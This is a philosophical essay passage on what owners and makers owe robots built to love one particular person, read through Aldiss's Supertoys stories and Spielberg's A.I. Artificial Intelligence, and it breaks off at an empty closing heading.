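# Child and companion robots built to love and then discarded

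## What it means to make a being that needs someone

*A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot boy, opens with a research meeting at a robot manufacturer. Professor Hobby, the inventor, wants to build a child robot that will love the parent who takes it home. A colleague asks whether anyone can get a human to love the robot back. In the dialogue as IMDb reproduces it, Hobby replies with a sales pitch about childless couples as a completely new market. If a robot could really love a person, she asks, "what responsibility does that person hold toward that Mecha in return?" (Mecha is the film's word for a robot.) Hobby agrees that this is a moral question, the oldest one of all, then asks, "didn't God create Adam to love him?"

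That reply changes the subject. The story of Adam is at most a precedent for making a creature in order to have its love, but the colleague had asked about the person the robot loves. In the film that is Monica, who has a gravely ill son and had no part in designing the robot. Some critics make the same shift as Hobby. Holmes (2004), in *Artificial Intelligence*, groups the question with *Paradise Lost* and *Frankenstein* as one about what creators owe to what they create, and Senses of Cinema's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* turns it into one about the creator's responsibility to love the creation. Monica isn't the creator, though she isn't quite a bystander either. As David Gamez points out in *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy*, the robot boy, David, has a neutral attitude to her until she reads him the seven words that permanently fix his love on her.

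Spielberg's film is the second of three works that develop the idea. Brian Aldiss's short story "Supertoys Last All Summer Long" (1969), which he continued in two more stories in 2001, is about a small boy who cannot win his mother's affection and does not know that he is a robot. Spielberg kept the boy and his mother, made the boy's love permanent, and had the mother leave him in a wood. The narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered robot that shops sell as company for children. She devotes herself to one sick girl until the girl has no more use for her. All three works raise the question of whether giving a being a need for one particular person strengthens the duty not to abandon it. Moral philosophers can consider that question without the robots.

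### The terms

A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. A man who kicks his neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour, but if he kicks the neighbour's dog, most people would say he wrongs the dog too. Philosophers also say that a moral patient has moral status, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines as there being reasons to treat it well for its own sake. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat other people. That reason concerns other people, so it doesn't give animals moral status. Likewise, someone who objects to dumping a robot child in a wood only because the family's other children might see is not treating the robot as a moral patient.

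A special duty is one that a person owes to a particular being because of their relationship or something the person did, beyond what everyone owes to everyone. *Special Obligations*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two examples that show the difference. Anyone who knows that a stranger's glass contains poison must warn the stranger. But suppose a friend has given up alcohol for Lent and someone has promised to remind her whenever she starts to drink. The person who promised has a duty to remind her because of that promise.

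Both kinds of duty can apply to one act. A parent has the same reason as everyone else not to kill his child, which is that the child is a moral patient, and a further reason because he is the parent. Killing one's own child may therefore be worse than killing a stranger's, even though the two children have the same moral status. So the strength of a duty is a bad guide to how much a being matters. If David's love does give Monica stronger duties to him, that would change only what she owes him, without making him more important than an unloving robot who is equally a moral patient.

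An engineered attachment is a bond to a person that a being's makers either built into it or built it to form. A rough analogy is the newly hatched goose, which follows the first moving thing it sees. This is usually its mother, but Gamez notes that it can be a football. A keeper who makes sure the gosling sees him first has arranged its attachment, though he didn't design the gosling. Hobby designs both the boy and his attachment, and the customer chooses the person he attaches to.

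A dependent desire can be satisfied only if someone else acts or feels a certain way. For example, a person who wants a friend's forgiveness can't get it by any amount of effort if the friend won't forgive. Thirst is not a dependent desire, because a thirsty person can usually fetch a glass of water.

Dependent desires and engineered attachments often occur separately. A fan who pines for a film star has a dependent desire that nobody engineered, and a gosling that follows a football has an attachment that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. David has both. The plot summary in SF Encyclopedia's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* describes him as designed for "an irrevocable craving for love". Once Monica has given the command, he starts "to ask for love in return".

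### Three desires that go by the name of love

"David loves Monica" could mean that he wants to be near her, that he wants her to love him, or that he wants her life to go well. Her leaving does different damage in each case.

When X leaves, it immediately frustrates the desire to be near X, whatever X feels. This desire is also the easiest of the three to satisfy, because X only has to stay. Monica could satisfy David's by keeping him in the house for fifty years, even if she felt nothing for him.

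The desire to be loved by X is different, because X's leaving doesn't automatically frustrate it. A mother who goes abroad to earn money may love the child she left behind the whole time, in which case the child has what it wants, although it may have no way of knowing. The child may also want to *know* that it is loved, and that further desire is much harder to satisfy once she has gone. A parent who is in the next room every evening but cannot warm to the child frustrates the desire to be loved daily, which is roughly the situation in Aldiss's first story. People can decide to stay, but they can't simply decide to love, which was the colleague's first worry in the meeting. So a duty to stay, even if Monica has one and keeps it, secures David's nearness to her but doesn't ensure that she loves him, which is his larger wish.

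The being may also want X to do well. X's departure may not frustrate this desire at all, and can even help fulfil it if X is better off without a robot in the house. The main exception is an X who needs looking after, such as an invalid who sends away the companion that was keeping her alive. This desire depends on X only in a loose sense, since X's health or luck may determine whether it is fulfilled without X doing anything toward the being.

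A manufacturer who wanted customers to feel free to leave would therefore build in the third desire and omit the first two. Leaving the companion would then frustrate none of its desires. But leaving might still be wrong, because losing things the companion never thought to want, such as safety, repair and interesting things to do, could also harm it.

### Ways of getting rid of a companion

Discarding a companion means getting rid of it in any way, whether by returning it to its maker or by destroying, storing, selling or abandoning it. All five remove the companion from the owner's life, but their effect on the companion depends mostly on whether it still wants its owner afterwards.

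Destroying a robot ends its desire to be with the person it was built to love. On one view this also ends the frustration, since nobody is left to miss that person. On another view, a desire can be frustrated after death. If a man asks his family to burn his letters and they publish them after he dies, many people think the family has thwarted his wish, even though he will never know. The destroyed robot's desire would likewise have failed for good. On either view, destruction also takes away whatever else the robot would have enjoyed. Judging destruction only by its effect on the robot's longing would leave out this loss.

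Putting a companion robot in storage with its power off interrupts its wanting, or at least its experience of wanting. It is presumably like a sleeping person, who still wants the job she applied for but doesn't suffer over it. The problem comes when someone switches the robot on again. David is accidentally frozen under the sea, and when machines revive him thousands of years later, he still loves Monica, who is long dead.

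Storage also lets an owner avoid ever making a decision. In Bright Lights Film Journal's *Human, mecha, supermecha and David*, a philosopher imagines a couple who switch off their children for a holiday, extend the holiday, come home no longer wanting to be parents, and leave the children switched off in a closet. He calls this "Potemkin" parenthood. Hiring a babysitter meets an obligation to a child, whereas switching the child off lets the parents escape having one. That seems right as a description of the parents, but how badly off the children are depends on whether anyone ever switches them back on.

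A being that is sold stays awake and goes to someone new, so the harm depends on whether its attachment is transferable, meaning that it can move to a new person if the first is lost. Teddy, the toy bear in Spielberg's film, first belongs to Monica's son, then to David, and seems to care about the whole household. Selling him to kind people would probably do him little lasting harm, but David, if sold, would still want Monica and not his new owner.

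What happens to a companion returned to its maker depends on the firm, which might find it another home, store it or, as in the film, destroy it. Gamez observes that a rule of destroying returned robots has a cynical advantage for the manufacturer, because it prevents a second-hand market in robot children. He expects that it would also lead many owners to abandon their robots rather than send them back to die. Monica abandons David in the forest instead of returning him, and the *Senses of Cinema* essay treats the scene as his deliverance from destruction, comparing him to Moses in the bulrushes.

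Abandonment here means discarding a being that still needs care without arranging for anyone to take over. Parents whose grown daughter moves out have not abandoned her. David, left in the wood, still wants Monica and has also lost her protection from dangers such as the fairs where crowds pay to see stray robots destroyed. Monica's choice is defensible only if such a life is better for him than none. It may well be, but she leaves without knowing whether it is.

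Whether someone else can take over matters a good deal. The philosopher David Archard, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the obligation to ensure that a child has someone acting as its parent from the job of acting as the parent oneself. On his account, people who cause a child to exist have the obligation, but they can meet it by finding good adoptive parents. That option exists for most children, and for Teddy. A maker who gives a robot a non-transferable attachment at least partly removes it, because another household could keep David safe and in good repair but couldn't give him the one thing he was designed to want.

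### The condition on the question

All of this assumes that the companion is a moral patient, because no one can owe a being anything, including special duties, unless it is one. If the companion is only equipment, Monica did not wrong it by leaving it in the wood. The *Bright Lights* essay notes that the colleague's question sets aside whether robots can love and assumes, for the sake of argument, that this one does.

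Gamez thinks the film focuses on the wrong condition. In his view, how people should treat a system depends on whether it is conscious, and its intelligence is irrelevant. If the robots have no experiences, David's pleading in the forest is just sound from a mechanism, and destroying robots before a crowd is a special effect. If they are conscious, the show resembles killing people or animals for entertainment. Gamez argues that nobody can tell which is true by watching the robots, because many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and that they would need a reliable theory linking physical states to conscious ones. He criticises both the colleague's question and a remark by Stanley Kubrick, who developed the film before Spielberg, about when machine intelligence deserves the same consideration as biological intelligence. The criticism fits Kubrick but is less fair to the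 colleague, who asked about a robot that could *genuinely* love. If genuine love is something felt, consciousness is already part of her question.

Gamez also proposes that we design companions that are not conscious and "treat them like toasters". This would avoid the problem if anyone could verify that the companions were not conscious. But Hobby already has robots that imitate affection, and he regards them as the old product. David is meant to sell because his love is real, and on Gamez's account of consciousness, that capacity for love also makes it possible to wrong him.

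The question is therefore what anyone owes a companion if it is a moral patient. It is reasonable to doubt that it is one, but that doubt doesn't settle what we would owe it if it were.

### Making and owing

Hobby and his colleague were discussing different questions. One is whether it is wrong to make a being that needs a particular person, and the other is what people owe such a being once it exists. Hobby and his firm face the first question before they build anything, and perhaps Monica does too before she reads out the words. All of them face the second afterwards.

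Whether it was right to create a being doesn't settle what it is owed afterward. Two people may conceive a child recklessly, but nobody thinks this excuses them from feeding it. Someone might also see nothing wrong in the firm building David or in Monica accepting him, and still think she wronged him by abandoning him in the forest.

Alistair Macleod holds that a voluntary act can create a special moral duty only if the act was morally permissible. That sounds right for a promise to help with a murder. But it also implies that if Hobby was wrong to build David, he has no special duty to him for having built him. This is a strange result, because a maker could then avoid duties by behaving worse.

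Special duties can come from wrongdoing as well as from undertakings such as promises. A driver who carelessly injures a cyclist owes the cyclist help *because* the driving was wrong. Wrongfully making a creature could likewise create a duty to repair the wrong done to it. The encyclopedia entry also reports the view that slaves owe their masters no special duties because the relationship has no value, but it would be perverse to conclude that the masters owed the slaves nothing. If it is unjust to have a being built to love you and then own it, that injustice might cancel what the robot owes its owner without cancelling what the owner owes the robot.

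The central question concerns the need for one particular person. Two robot children might be equally conscious and equally helpless, but one would thrive with any decent guardian, while the other would thrive only with Monica, because an engineer designed it that way and she spoke the words that bound it to her. Monica has strong reasons not to leave either of them alone in a wood. But if a good home is waiting for both, people can disagree about whether she has more reason to stay with the second, and whether the engineer's role strengthens or weakens that child's claim on her.

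## Aldiss's Supertoys stories, 1969 and 2001

Fiction already had robot children who disappointed their parents in the 1950s. In Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, the scientist Dr Tenma loses his son in a road accident and builds a robot in the boy's likeness. He is happy with it until he notices that it doesn't grow, although he built it that way himself. He decides that it can never replace his son and sells it to a circus. The robot, Astro, does well in the end because another scientist takes him in and becomes a father to him.

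Brian Aldiss's "Supertoys Last All Summer Long" (1969) has no such rescue. The story is about two thousand words long and takes place in a single day. Monica Swinton and her husband Henry live in a windowless flat half a kilometre up a city block, inside a hologram of a Georgian house with a garden where it is always summer. The world outside is so overcrowded that couples need the government's permission to conceive, and the Swintons have waited four years for theirs. Meanwhile they have David, a boy of three (five in later versions), and his robot bear, Teddy. The reader learns only on the last page that David is a robot too.

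### Monica and David

The narrator says early on that Monica "had tried to love him", and the tense suggests that she has more or less stopped trying. She has just shown David a rose, and he has grabbed it and run off to float it in his paddling pool. Later, alone with nothing to do, she considers painting, calling her friends, waiting for Henry and, last of all, playing with David.

When she does call him, Teddy appears instead and says that David is in the garden. She makes the bear admit that David told him to say so, then asks whether David is afraid of her. Teddy says that David loves her. "Why can't we communicate?" she asks, and Teddy replies that David is upstairs. His circuits are very simple and he has probably misunderstood the question, but it is a good answer and it stops her. She could go up and hold the boy, but she stands in the living room with a face so blank that it frightens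 David, who has crept outside and is looking through the window. By the time she reaches the nursery, David has called himself no good and told Teddy that they should run away.

Monica finds dozens of unfinished letters to her in David's desk. Many are in crayon, with the colour changing at every character, because David couldn't think what to say and Teddy could only suggest using crayons. One breaks off at "do you love me as much", another at "guess how much I love". In a third he tells her that he is her "one and only son". Monica drops the letters on the floor and bursts into tears.

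The question in the first of those letters shows the dependent desire behind David's unhappiness. He wants Monica to love him, and no letter, however well written, could make her do so. Teddy assures him that she does, but the narrator has already mentioned that Teddy "specialized in comfort", so his assurance isn't evidence of her love. David has a better reason to doubt it. "If she loved me, then why can't I talk to her?" he asks. Monica also asks Teddy why she can't talk to David.

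Then the afternoon post brings news that the Swintons have won the week's parenthood lottery. Henry comes home, and he and Monica dance round the room until they notice David and Teddy watching through the window. Henry asks what they should do about them. Monica says Teddy is no trouble, but David's "verbal communication center" is still faulty and she thinks he will have to go back to the factory again. Henry says they'll see how he does before the baby is born.

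She presumably means the fault that had made her cry that afternoon. David's letters stop in the middle because he can't find the words to tell her how much he loves her. Now that she has another child to look forward to, she treats that failure as a mechanical defect.

The story ends before anyone sends David anywhere. In Locus' *Supertoys Last All Summer Long and other stories of future time*, a 2001 review, Mark R. Kelly describes the parents as ready to abandon David as soon as they can have a real child, which is a fair guess about what they will do. But "again" means that David has been to the factory before and come back, and Henry makes the decision depend on how David gets on. At the end, David still doesn't know that he is a machine, and he picks another rose to lie on his pillow because it reminds him of his mother.

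### Did anyone design David to love her?

In Spielberg's film, the robot boy loves his mother because a manufacturer designed him to. In the 1969 story David clearly loves his mother, but Aldiss never explains where that love came from. He explained it much later, in an interview for BBC News' *The mind behind AI* (2001). He recalled that people in the 1960s thought of the brain as a kind of computer, so it was easy to imagine programming an android boy to believe that he was a real boy and that he loved his mother. By 2001 Aldiss had spent years arguing with Stanley Kubrick over how to film the story, which may have coloured his memory of it. In *Stanley Kubrick's house*, a 2014 recording, Aldiss mentioned only David's belief that he was a real boy.

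If engineers give a machine the mind of a small child and let it think it is a certain woman's son, it will probably want her to love it, even if nobody designed it to. The engineers may simply not have thought this through, whereas deliberately building in a craving for love is at least a choice. But they could easily have predicted the result, and it is just as hard on the child.

Not knowing that he is a robot also makes David's position worse. If he knew, he could blame his mother's coldness on that. Instead he looks for the reason in his own behaviour and decides he is no good. The psychiatrist he visits seems to come nearest to the truth, and David hates him for making him "feel I'm not real".

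### A cure for other people's loneliness

While Monica is alone in the house, Henry is at a company lunch. He is managing director of Synthank, which sells artificial life-forms, including miniature dinosaurs and a very popular tapeworm that lets rich people overeat and stay slim while three-quarters of the world starves. When his neighbour at the table says he is sorry Monica couldn't come, Henry replies that she prefers to stay at home thinking beautiful thoughts. He then launches a serving-man, the company's first product with any intelligence. He tells the guests it is sad that millions of people suffer from "increasing loneliness and isolation". He promises that the serving-man will always answer them and never be bored, however dull the conversation, and that later models will end personal isolation altogether.

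Henry already has an artificial companion in his own house, and it hasn't cured anyone's loneliness. "Mummy's lonely. That's why she had you," Teddy tells David. David replies that she has Daddy, while he has nobody but Teddy, and he is lonely too. In his speech Henry talks only about customers being lonely, and it doesn't occur to him that a companion good enough to relieve loneliness might also be able to feel it.

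David's bear and psychiatrist show that someone has thought about his needs, but they can only soothe him. Nobody seems to have asked what he would need from Monica, or what should happen to him if she couldn't provide it. Teddy, however, seems to need very little from anyone. Monica says "He works well" and has no plans to send him back.

A further problem is that a robot child like David suits couples who hope to stop needing one. They are waiting for a licence to have a baby, which is awarded by a weekly lottery. Anyone selling such robots could foresee that many would become surplus once their owners won a licence, and could have arranged somewhere for them to go, but there is no sign that anyone has. Aldiss said the title, "Supertoys Last All Summer Long", is pretty but "not so nice" when you think about it, because summer doesn't last forever.

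### Are the parents to blame?

Donna Ross Hooley, in *What's Past is Prologue*, thinks readers are so busy waiting for Teddy, the bear, to run amok, and then so pleased to have learned that David is a robot, that they don't look hard at Henry and Monica. They expect something awful from Teddy "only to discover it was the parents all along". Hooley argues that Henry is a monster because he acts like a machine, with purpose but no empathy. He gives his wife a robot son much as he might give her a dog or a luxury car. Hooley is kinder to Monica, who feels guilty and sometimes suspects that David is more than a toy, but she thinks Monica takes the easy way out and follows her husband.

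Hooley goes beyond the story when she writes that the couple plan to turn David off, which neither of them proposes. Her best evidence is a staged reading at a conference in 2000, in which Henry added that they would sell David and keep Teddy. That line would settle the matter, but it isn't in the 1969 text. Monica also doesn't exactly follow Henry in the last scene. She brings up the factory, and he agrees but puts off the decision. She does use his kind of language, though. "Verbal communication center" sounds like a term from a service manual, and a woman who has just wept over her son's letters might find it a relief to talk that way.

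It is also hard to blame Monica for not loving David. She is alone all day, the state has made her wait four years for a child, and she tells Henry that she was in despair. She tried to love David and couldn't. She could still have kept him company, but on the afternoon we see, she is slow to go upstairs to him. David makes this harder by hiding from her. The worst thing she does is discuss him as a faulty appliance while he watches through the glass, and Hooley's charge is fair on that point.

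The company's share of the blame is harder to work out. Hooley takes David to be a Synthank prototype that Henry has brought home to test, with Monica as "an experimental Mummy". If so, blaming Henry as a parent is much the same as blaming the company, and Monica is closer to a test subject than a culprit. But Aldiss never identifies David's maker in the 1969 story. Henry describes "super-toys" as lifeless plastic things already on the market and doesn't say his own firm makes them, so he may be just another customer. In that case, some other business has been putting machines that think they are children into the homes of people who may soon have no use for them, and Hooley understates its responsibility.

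She also argues that it makes no difference whether David is sentient, because he affects the household as a troubled child would. This is a reason to worry about the Swintons, not about David himself, and it resembles Kant's reason for not being cruel to animals. Her claim elsewhere that "somebody is home" when David talks to himself is a stronger argument for concern about him.

Aldiss's description is gentler than hers. He told BBC News that David could never please his mother however he tried, and that the essence of the story was "love and the failure of love". In Matthew Sweet's *Brian Aldiss*, a newspaper interview from the same month, he wished that "some gloomy French director" had filmed the stories as "an inward psychological drama". Neither remark suggests that he meant to expose a pair of villains. A mother can fail to love her child without wronging him, even if he is as miserable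 as if she had wronged him.

### The sequels

Aldiss returned to the Swintons about thirty years later, after Kubrick had bought the film rights and died without making the film. The A.V. Club's *Brian Aldiss*, a review of the 2001 collection, describes the two new stories as increasingly striking and as making the point more sharply. They are also more explicit about what becomes of David.

*Um robô simulacro* (Baldo, 2012) relates that the Swintons' baby has died by the start of "Supertoys When Winter Comes". The garden is now set to winter, and David and Teddy play on a frozen ornamental pond. David no longer has the rival who threatened him in the first story, but he is no better off. Henry is about to make his company the world's biggest producer of synthetics, and he tells Monica that they will be able to move somewhere better, buy newer synthetics and get rid of David and Teddy. Monica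 is still so lonely that she confides in thousands of strangers on a computer network. Baldo suggests that she can't accept David as a son partly because he will never grow up, which was also Dr Tenma's complaint.

David and Teddy look at the wrecked body of the serving-man, Jules, and aren't much troubled, because Jules is an android and it is always possible to buy another. Then David learns that he is an android too. According to Kelly's review in Locus, Monica tells him in a fit of anger, and he sees the truth in Teddy's cracked plastic face. He screams, runs wild and smashes the controls of the house, and the garden and mansion vanish to reveal a ruin. By the end Monica is dead, and David tells her that he *is* human, because he has feelings as real people do.

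David had a right to know what he was, though Monica could hardly have chosen a worse way to tell him. Learning the truth doesn't stop him from wanting a mother. If his love had rested only on the belief that he was her real son, it ought to have weakened when she corrected him, yet he is still pleading his case to her after her death. A maker who tried to end such an attachment by telling the robot what it was would probably fail.

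In "Supertoys in Other Seasons" David travels to Throwaway Town, where machines go when people no longer have a use for them. A spidery robot on the road tells him that machines don't have mothers. He finds shelter with an old supermarket robot and meets a troupe of dancing machines that perform whether or not anybody is watching. The inhabitants repair one another, so David has some help, although no human arranged it. He misses Teddy. When someone asks whom he belonged to, he says that he had a father called Henry Swinton, who was usually away.

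Baldo notes that David pines for the bear and not for Monica, and wonders whether he has a programme for love that isn't tied to anyone in particular, which would make his attachment transferable. But on the road to Throwaway Town David also says that the world got big after his mummy died, which sounds like grief. A child may complain more about a lost friend than a dead parent because he can still hope to get the friend back.

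### Fetching him back

Henry, meanwhile, overreaches by urging his partners at a seaside hotel to pay for a scheme to control the atmosphere of Mars. They refuse, and his career collapses. He takes off his shoes, walks on a real beach, and begins to think about Monica and the toy son he had ignored. Then he goes to Throwaway Town and collects David. Baldo reads this as the point where David stops being Henry's property and becomes his child.

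Henry, whom David had called his father, rescues him from a scrapyard. But Henry can't give him what he asked for in his crayon letters, because only Monica could have done that and she is dead. An owner who takes back an abandoned companion may find that the person it most wanted is gone.

Henry's motives are similar to Monica's. He has lost his wife and his career, and he seems to come for David because he is lonely. There is nothing wrong with wanting company, and most parents have children partly for their own sake. But Henry thought of David when he had very little else left, and it is unclear whether he would have come if the partners had approved the Mars scheme.

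Henry's return ends David's abandonment but doesn't undo it. A father who leaves his son in an orphanage for a year and then takes him home still has to answer for that year. If wrongdoing can create special duties, Henry now owes David some repair on top of the ordinary care he owed him all along, and treating him as a son from now on provides only the ordinary care.

According to Kelly's review in Locus, Henry takes David to the factory he came from and has him upgraded to a neural brain. In the 1969 story, Monica had wanted to send David back to the factory, so the purpose of this visit matters. A new brain might let David say what he couldn't say in his letters, or it might just give Henry a more satisfactory son, and the operation would look the same from outside. If David keeps his memories and attachments, the upgrade is something like surgery, but if he loses them, Henry has discarded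 the old David and brought home a successor in the same body.

At the factory David meets a thousand replicas of himself. In *Steven Spielberg steps into the breach*, Aldiss recalled that in his original idea the boy sees a production line of himself and dies of shock. The shock is understandable, since David had called himself Monica's one and only son and had thought Jules disposable because there were others like him. In the published story he survives, and Henry is with him. Henry had sold robots for years, so he already had good reason to know that they come in series. The factory could presumably have supplied him with another David in better condition, but he went to the dump to look for the one who had lived in his house.

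## A.I. Artificial Intelligence: love fixed on one person

Stanley Kubrick spent about twenty years trying to make a film of Aldiss's first Supertoys story. Accounts differ on whether he bought the rights in the early 1970s or the early 1980s. He hired Aldiss to help with the script, but he wanted a fairy tale modelled on Carlo Collodi's *Pinocchio*, which Aldiss thought was wrong for the story. Kubrick dismissed him in 1989. The novelist Ian Watson then wrote a ninety-page outline. After Kubrick died in 1999, Spielberg turned Watson's outline into a script in about three and a half months, according to the critic Rosenbaum in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2001).

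The film came out in June 2001 and earned about $236 million, two-thirds of it outside the United States and Canada. Many critics accused Spielberg of adding a sentimental ending to a colder film by Kubrick. Watson replied that he had written the ending for Kubrick. Spielberg said that the sweetest parts were Kubrick's and that his own contribution was the dark middle, including the Flesh Fair, where crowds watch stray robots being destroyed.

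David has heard Monica, his mother, read *Pinocchio* aloud, and after she leaves him he decides that if the Blue Fairy turns him into a real boy, Monica will love him and take him home. As Gamez points out, Collodi's puppet is a very different character. Pinocchio is selfish and easily distracted, and doesn't care much about becoming a boy until he has learned to work and to be tender to his father. David is devoted from the start, and wants to be real only to get Monica back. Pinocchio becomes a boy by curing his own faults, but David has no such faults, so he blames the fact that he is a machine, much as Aldiss's David decided that he was no good. Gamez doubts that the Blue Fairy could have helped, because even if someone rebuilt David out of living tissue, he would still lack the history that Monica shares with her own son.

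### Seven words and a rule

In the film, unlike in Aldiss's story, David comes to love Monica because she reads him seven unconnected words, including "cirrus", "tulip" and "hurricane". The film calls this imprinting, and it is irreversible. Hobby's company, Cybertronics, requires owners to return an imprinted child they no longer want, and then destroys him.

If the bond were permanent but the company did not destroy returned children, Monica could look for another family for David. He would be safe with them, although he would still want her. If the bond were reversible, the company could undo it and find him a new home instead of destroying him. Gamez similarly argues that if David only simulated love, as the older robots do, he would not need to go back for disposal. The company destroys returned children because their permanent bond means it can't decently resell them.

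The rule could spare a robot from pining forever, but he would pine only because Hobby wanted "a love that will never end". Nothing in the film suggests that Hobby's engineers could not have made a shorter or more flexible love. Gamez notes that even in sheep, an injection of the hormone oxytocin can reopen the period in which a lamb forms its bond. He suggests that the permanence is for the buyer, who may feel special and need never worry that the robot will prefer someone else. The design therefore protects only the owner from being abandoned.

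Love fixed on one person would also be bad for a robot whose owner never stopped loving it. Soon after Monica reads the words, David asks her whether she will die. He correctly works out that he will eventually be alone, as the philosopher in Bright Lights Film Journal observes. Human children usually lose their parents too, but most of them have grown up by then and have other people to love. Hobby wants a "freeze-frame" of a child. The philosopher complains that the film leaves unclear whether David can mature mentally, since he learns from *Pinocchio* yet remains an eleven-year-old. If he could mature, he would presumably develop other needs and stop being only his mother's boy, which would have been a kinder remedy for the imprinting than anything Cybertronics offers.

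The same philosopher imagines an improved model, David 2.0, who eats convincingly, blinks, sleeps, can mature, has no off-switch and stops working after twenty years. He suggests these changes because parents might find such a robot easier to love. They probably would, and that would help David most of the time. But if his parents still didn't love him, only the ability to mature would help him much.

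### Martin comes home

Cybertronics gives its first imprinting child to Henry Swinton, an employee whose son Martin lies frozen until doctors can cure his illness. When Henry brings David home, Monica is horrified. According to Peter Chattaway's review in *Christianity Today*, she objects that nothing can replace Martin, who isn't dead. She is right, but she doesn't ask what would happen to David if Martin recovered, and nobody at Cybertronics seems to have asked either. The company's intended customers, couples waiting for a licence to have a baby, would face much the same problem if they got one.

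Henry explains the seven words and the rule to Monica, who gradually warms to David and decides to go ahead. She has to end the list with names, and Rosenbaum notices that she says her own twice and leaves out her husband's. The bond doesn't include Henry, although he brought David home. David starts calling Monica Mommy but still calls Henry by his first name.

Then Martin is cured and comes home jealous. He goads David into eating spinach, which breaks him. Monica holds David's hand during the repairs, until he cheerfully tells her that it doesn't hurt. Tim Kreider (2002), in an essay for *Film Quarterly*, says she then pulls free and leaves David's hand hanging in the air, whereas the Bright Lights philosopher says she shakes off her doubts and returns to his side. Either way, his cheerfulness disturbs her, perhaps because she feels foolish comforting someone who isn't in pain.

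Two accidents follow. Martin makes David promise to carry out a secret mission, then tells him to cut off a lock of Monica's hair, and David nearly puts the scissors in her eye. Gamez treats this as a dilemma David can't resolve, because David seems to have one rule against harming people and another about keeping promises. At Martin's birthday party, some boys threaten David with a knife. He clings to Martin in fear, both fall into the pool, and Martin almost drowns. The adults rescue Martin and leave David on the bottom, where he is in no danger but doesn't understand what has happened.

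Other children provoked both accidents, and neither shows ill will in David. That might have been a reason to supervise the children, or to ask Henry's colleagues to adjust how David reacts to a threat. But it isn't fair to ask a mother who has just watched her son nearly drown to test whether it will happen again.

Keeping David puts Martin at some risk and sets Monica against Henry. Returning him means his death. Giving him secretly to another family would break the rule and leave him longing for her, but he would be safe. She could also lodge him somewhere and visit, which would give him part of what he wants but tie her to him for the rest of her life. Because of the imprinting and the rule, every choice is bad for somebody, but some are clearly worse for David than others.

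### The woods

Monica sets off to return David to the company and stops in a forest on the way. She gives him some money, leaves Teddy with him, and warns him to avoid people and Flesh Fairs. He apologises for not being real and asks whether he can come home if he becomes real. She tells him stories aren't real. Her last words to him, as Senses of Cinema quotes them, are "I'm sorry I didn't tell you about the world."

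Kreider calls Monica's abandonment of David in the forest craven, and far crueller than having him destroyed. David's later behaviour gives some evidence about whether it was crueller. At the Flesh Fair he still wants to live, despite what he has lost. He begs for his life, and the crowd, seeing a frightened child, refuses to kill him. Later, in Manhattan, he lets himself fall from a skyscraper, so Kreider could say that the cruelty took time to have its effect. Monica could not have foreseen either event in any detail. Leaving him in the forest was also not obviously the easy way out for her, since Henry wanted him returned and the rule required it. "Craven" seems too strong, although she did spare herself handing him over.

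Monica apologizes for something she could have put right much earlier. She had known since David asked about death that he would outlive her, so she had reason to teach him how people treat robots, help him find friends besides a toy bear, and make sure he understood what he was. Gamez thinks David never fully grasps that he is a mecha. She owed him this preparation even if she meant to keep him forever, and it would have taken nothing away from Martin.

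When Monica abandons David, she tells him that he isn't real and that he can't stay. He mistakenly concludes, as a child might, that he can't stay because he isn't real, and he spends two thousand years trying to become real so that he can return to her.

### The boxes in Manhattan

David's search for the Blue Fairy takes him to an oracle called Dr Know, whose clue sends him to Hobby's laboratory in the flooded ruins of Manhattan. Hobby planted the clue, so he knew by then that David was lost and looking for a way back to his mother, and he let David make the journey alone. When David arrives, Hobby treats him as a successful experiment. Rosenbaum observes that Hobby "delights in David's misery" because it proves that the design works.

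In the laboratory David meets another David, takes him for a rival and smashes him with a lamp. Hobby, who made David in the likeness of his own dead son, then tells him that the son was one of a kind, but that David is "the first of a kind". When Hobby goes out to fetch his team, David finds rows of unfinished copies of himself, and boxes labelled David and Darlene ready for delivery, with the slogan "At last a love of your own". He then throws himself off the building.

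The boxed robots count heavily against Hobby. When his colleague asked what a person would owe a robot that loved them, nobody had built one. Since then he has built one, its owner has abandoned it, and he is about to ship more that love in the same way. He also has less excuse than most people for not seeing what is wrong with this, because he lost a child and could not transfer his love to anyone else, even a machine with the boy's face. He knows what it is to need one person who is never coming back, and he deliberately built that need into David.

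The Bright Lights philosopher thinks that Hobby and David are both wrong about the copies. In his view a robot, like an identical twin, is unique because of what has happened to it. No other David was Monica's first robot son or survived that Flesh Fair. This seems right, and it means that if Cybertronics had offered Monica a new David, taking good care of him would have done nothing to settle what she owed the one she left in the forest.

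### Dividing the blame

Professor Hobby made the decisive choice by asking for a robot child whose love would never end and who would never grow up. Before he started, a colleague had asked what responsibility a person would have toward a robot that loved them. The project gave Hobby a scientific triumph and a kind of monument to his dead son. When the robot, David, turned up alive, Hobby could have taken him in, but he left David alone in a room next to boxes of identical robots.

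Cybertronics made the return rule and also chose where to test David. Kreider quotes its reason for picking Henry, "loyalty to the firm", and argues that the company took advantage of Monica's grief. The charge is fair. A careful manufacturer would have started with a family in which no other child was likely to come back, and would have set money aside to care for robots whose owners gave them up. Cybertronics stood to profit from a large new market and passed nearly all the risk on to David and his owners.

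Henry helped to cause both David's arrival and his removal, though he is easy to overlook because he is a rather dull man who mostly wants his family to be all right. He brought David home without the agreement of his wife, Monica. He hoped to cheer her up, and he also had something to gain at work. He knew the rule well enough to explain it to her. His fear for Martin is reasonable, but he pressed Monica to send David back and left it to her to drive him away.

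Monica was grieving, and the company had designed its product to appeal to people in her condition, so her decision to read the words was less free than it looks. Her position resembles that of the "experimental Mummy" that Hooley saw in Aldiss's story. But the warning was clear, and she could have kept David for a year without reading the words. By reading them, she gained a child's devotion at a time when she badly wanted a child. Gigolo Joe, a robot prostitute whom David meets on his travels, tells him that Monica loves only what David does for her, as Joe's customers love only what Joe does for them. That is too harsh, because Monica weeps as she drives away, and Chattaway thinks that the separation tears them both apart.

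I would put most of the blame on Hobby and the company, then on Henry, and the least on Monica, though only she could have given David what he wanted. The others could still have given him safety and a home, which was a good deal more than he got.

### Is it love?

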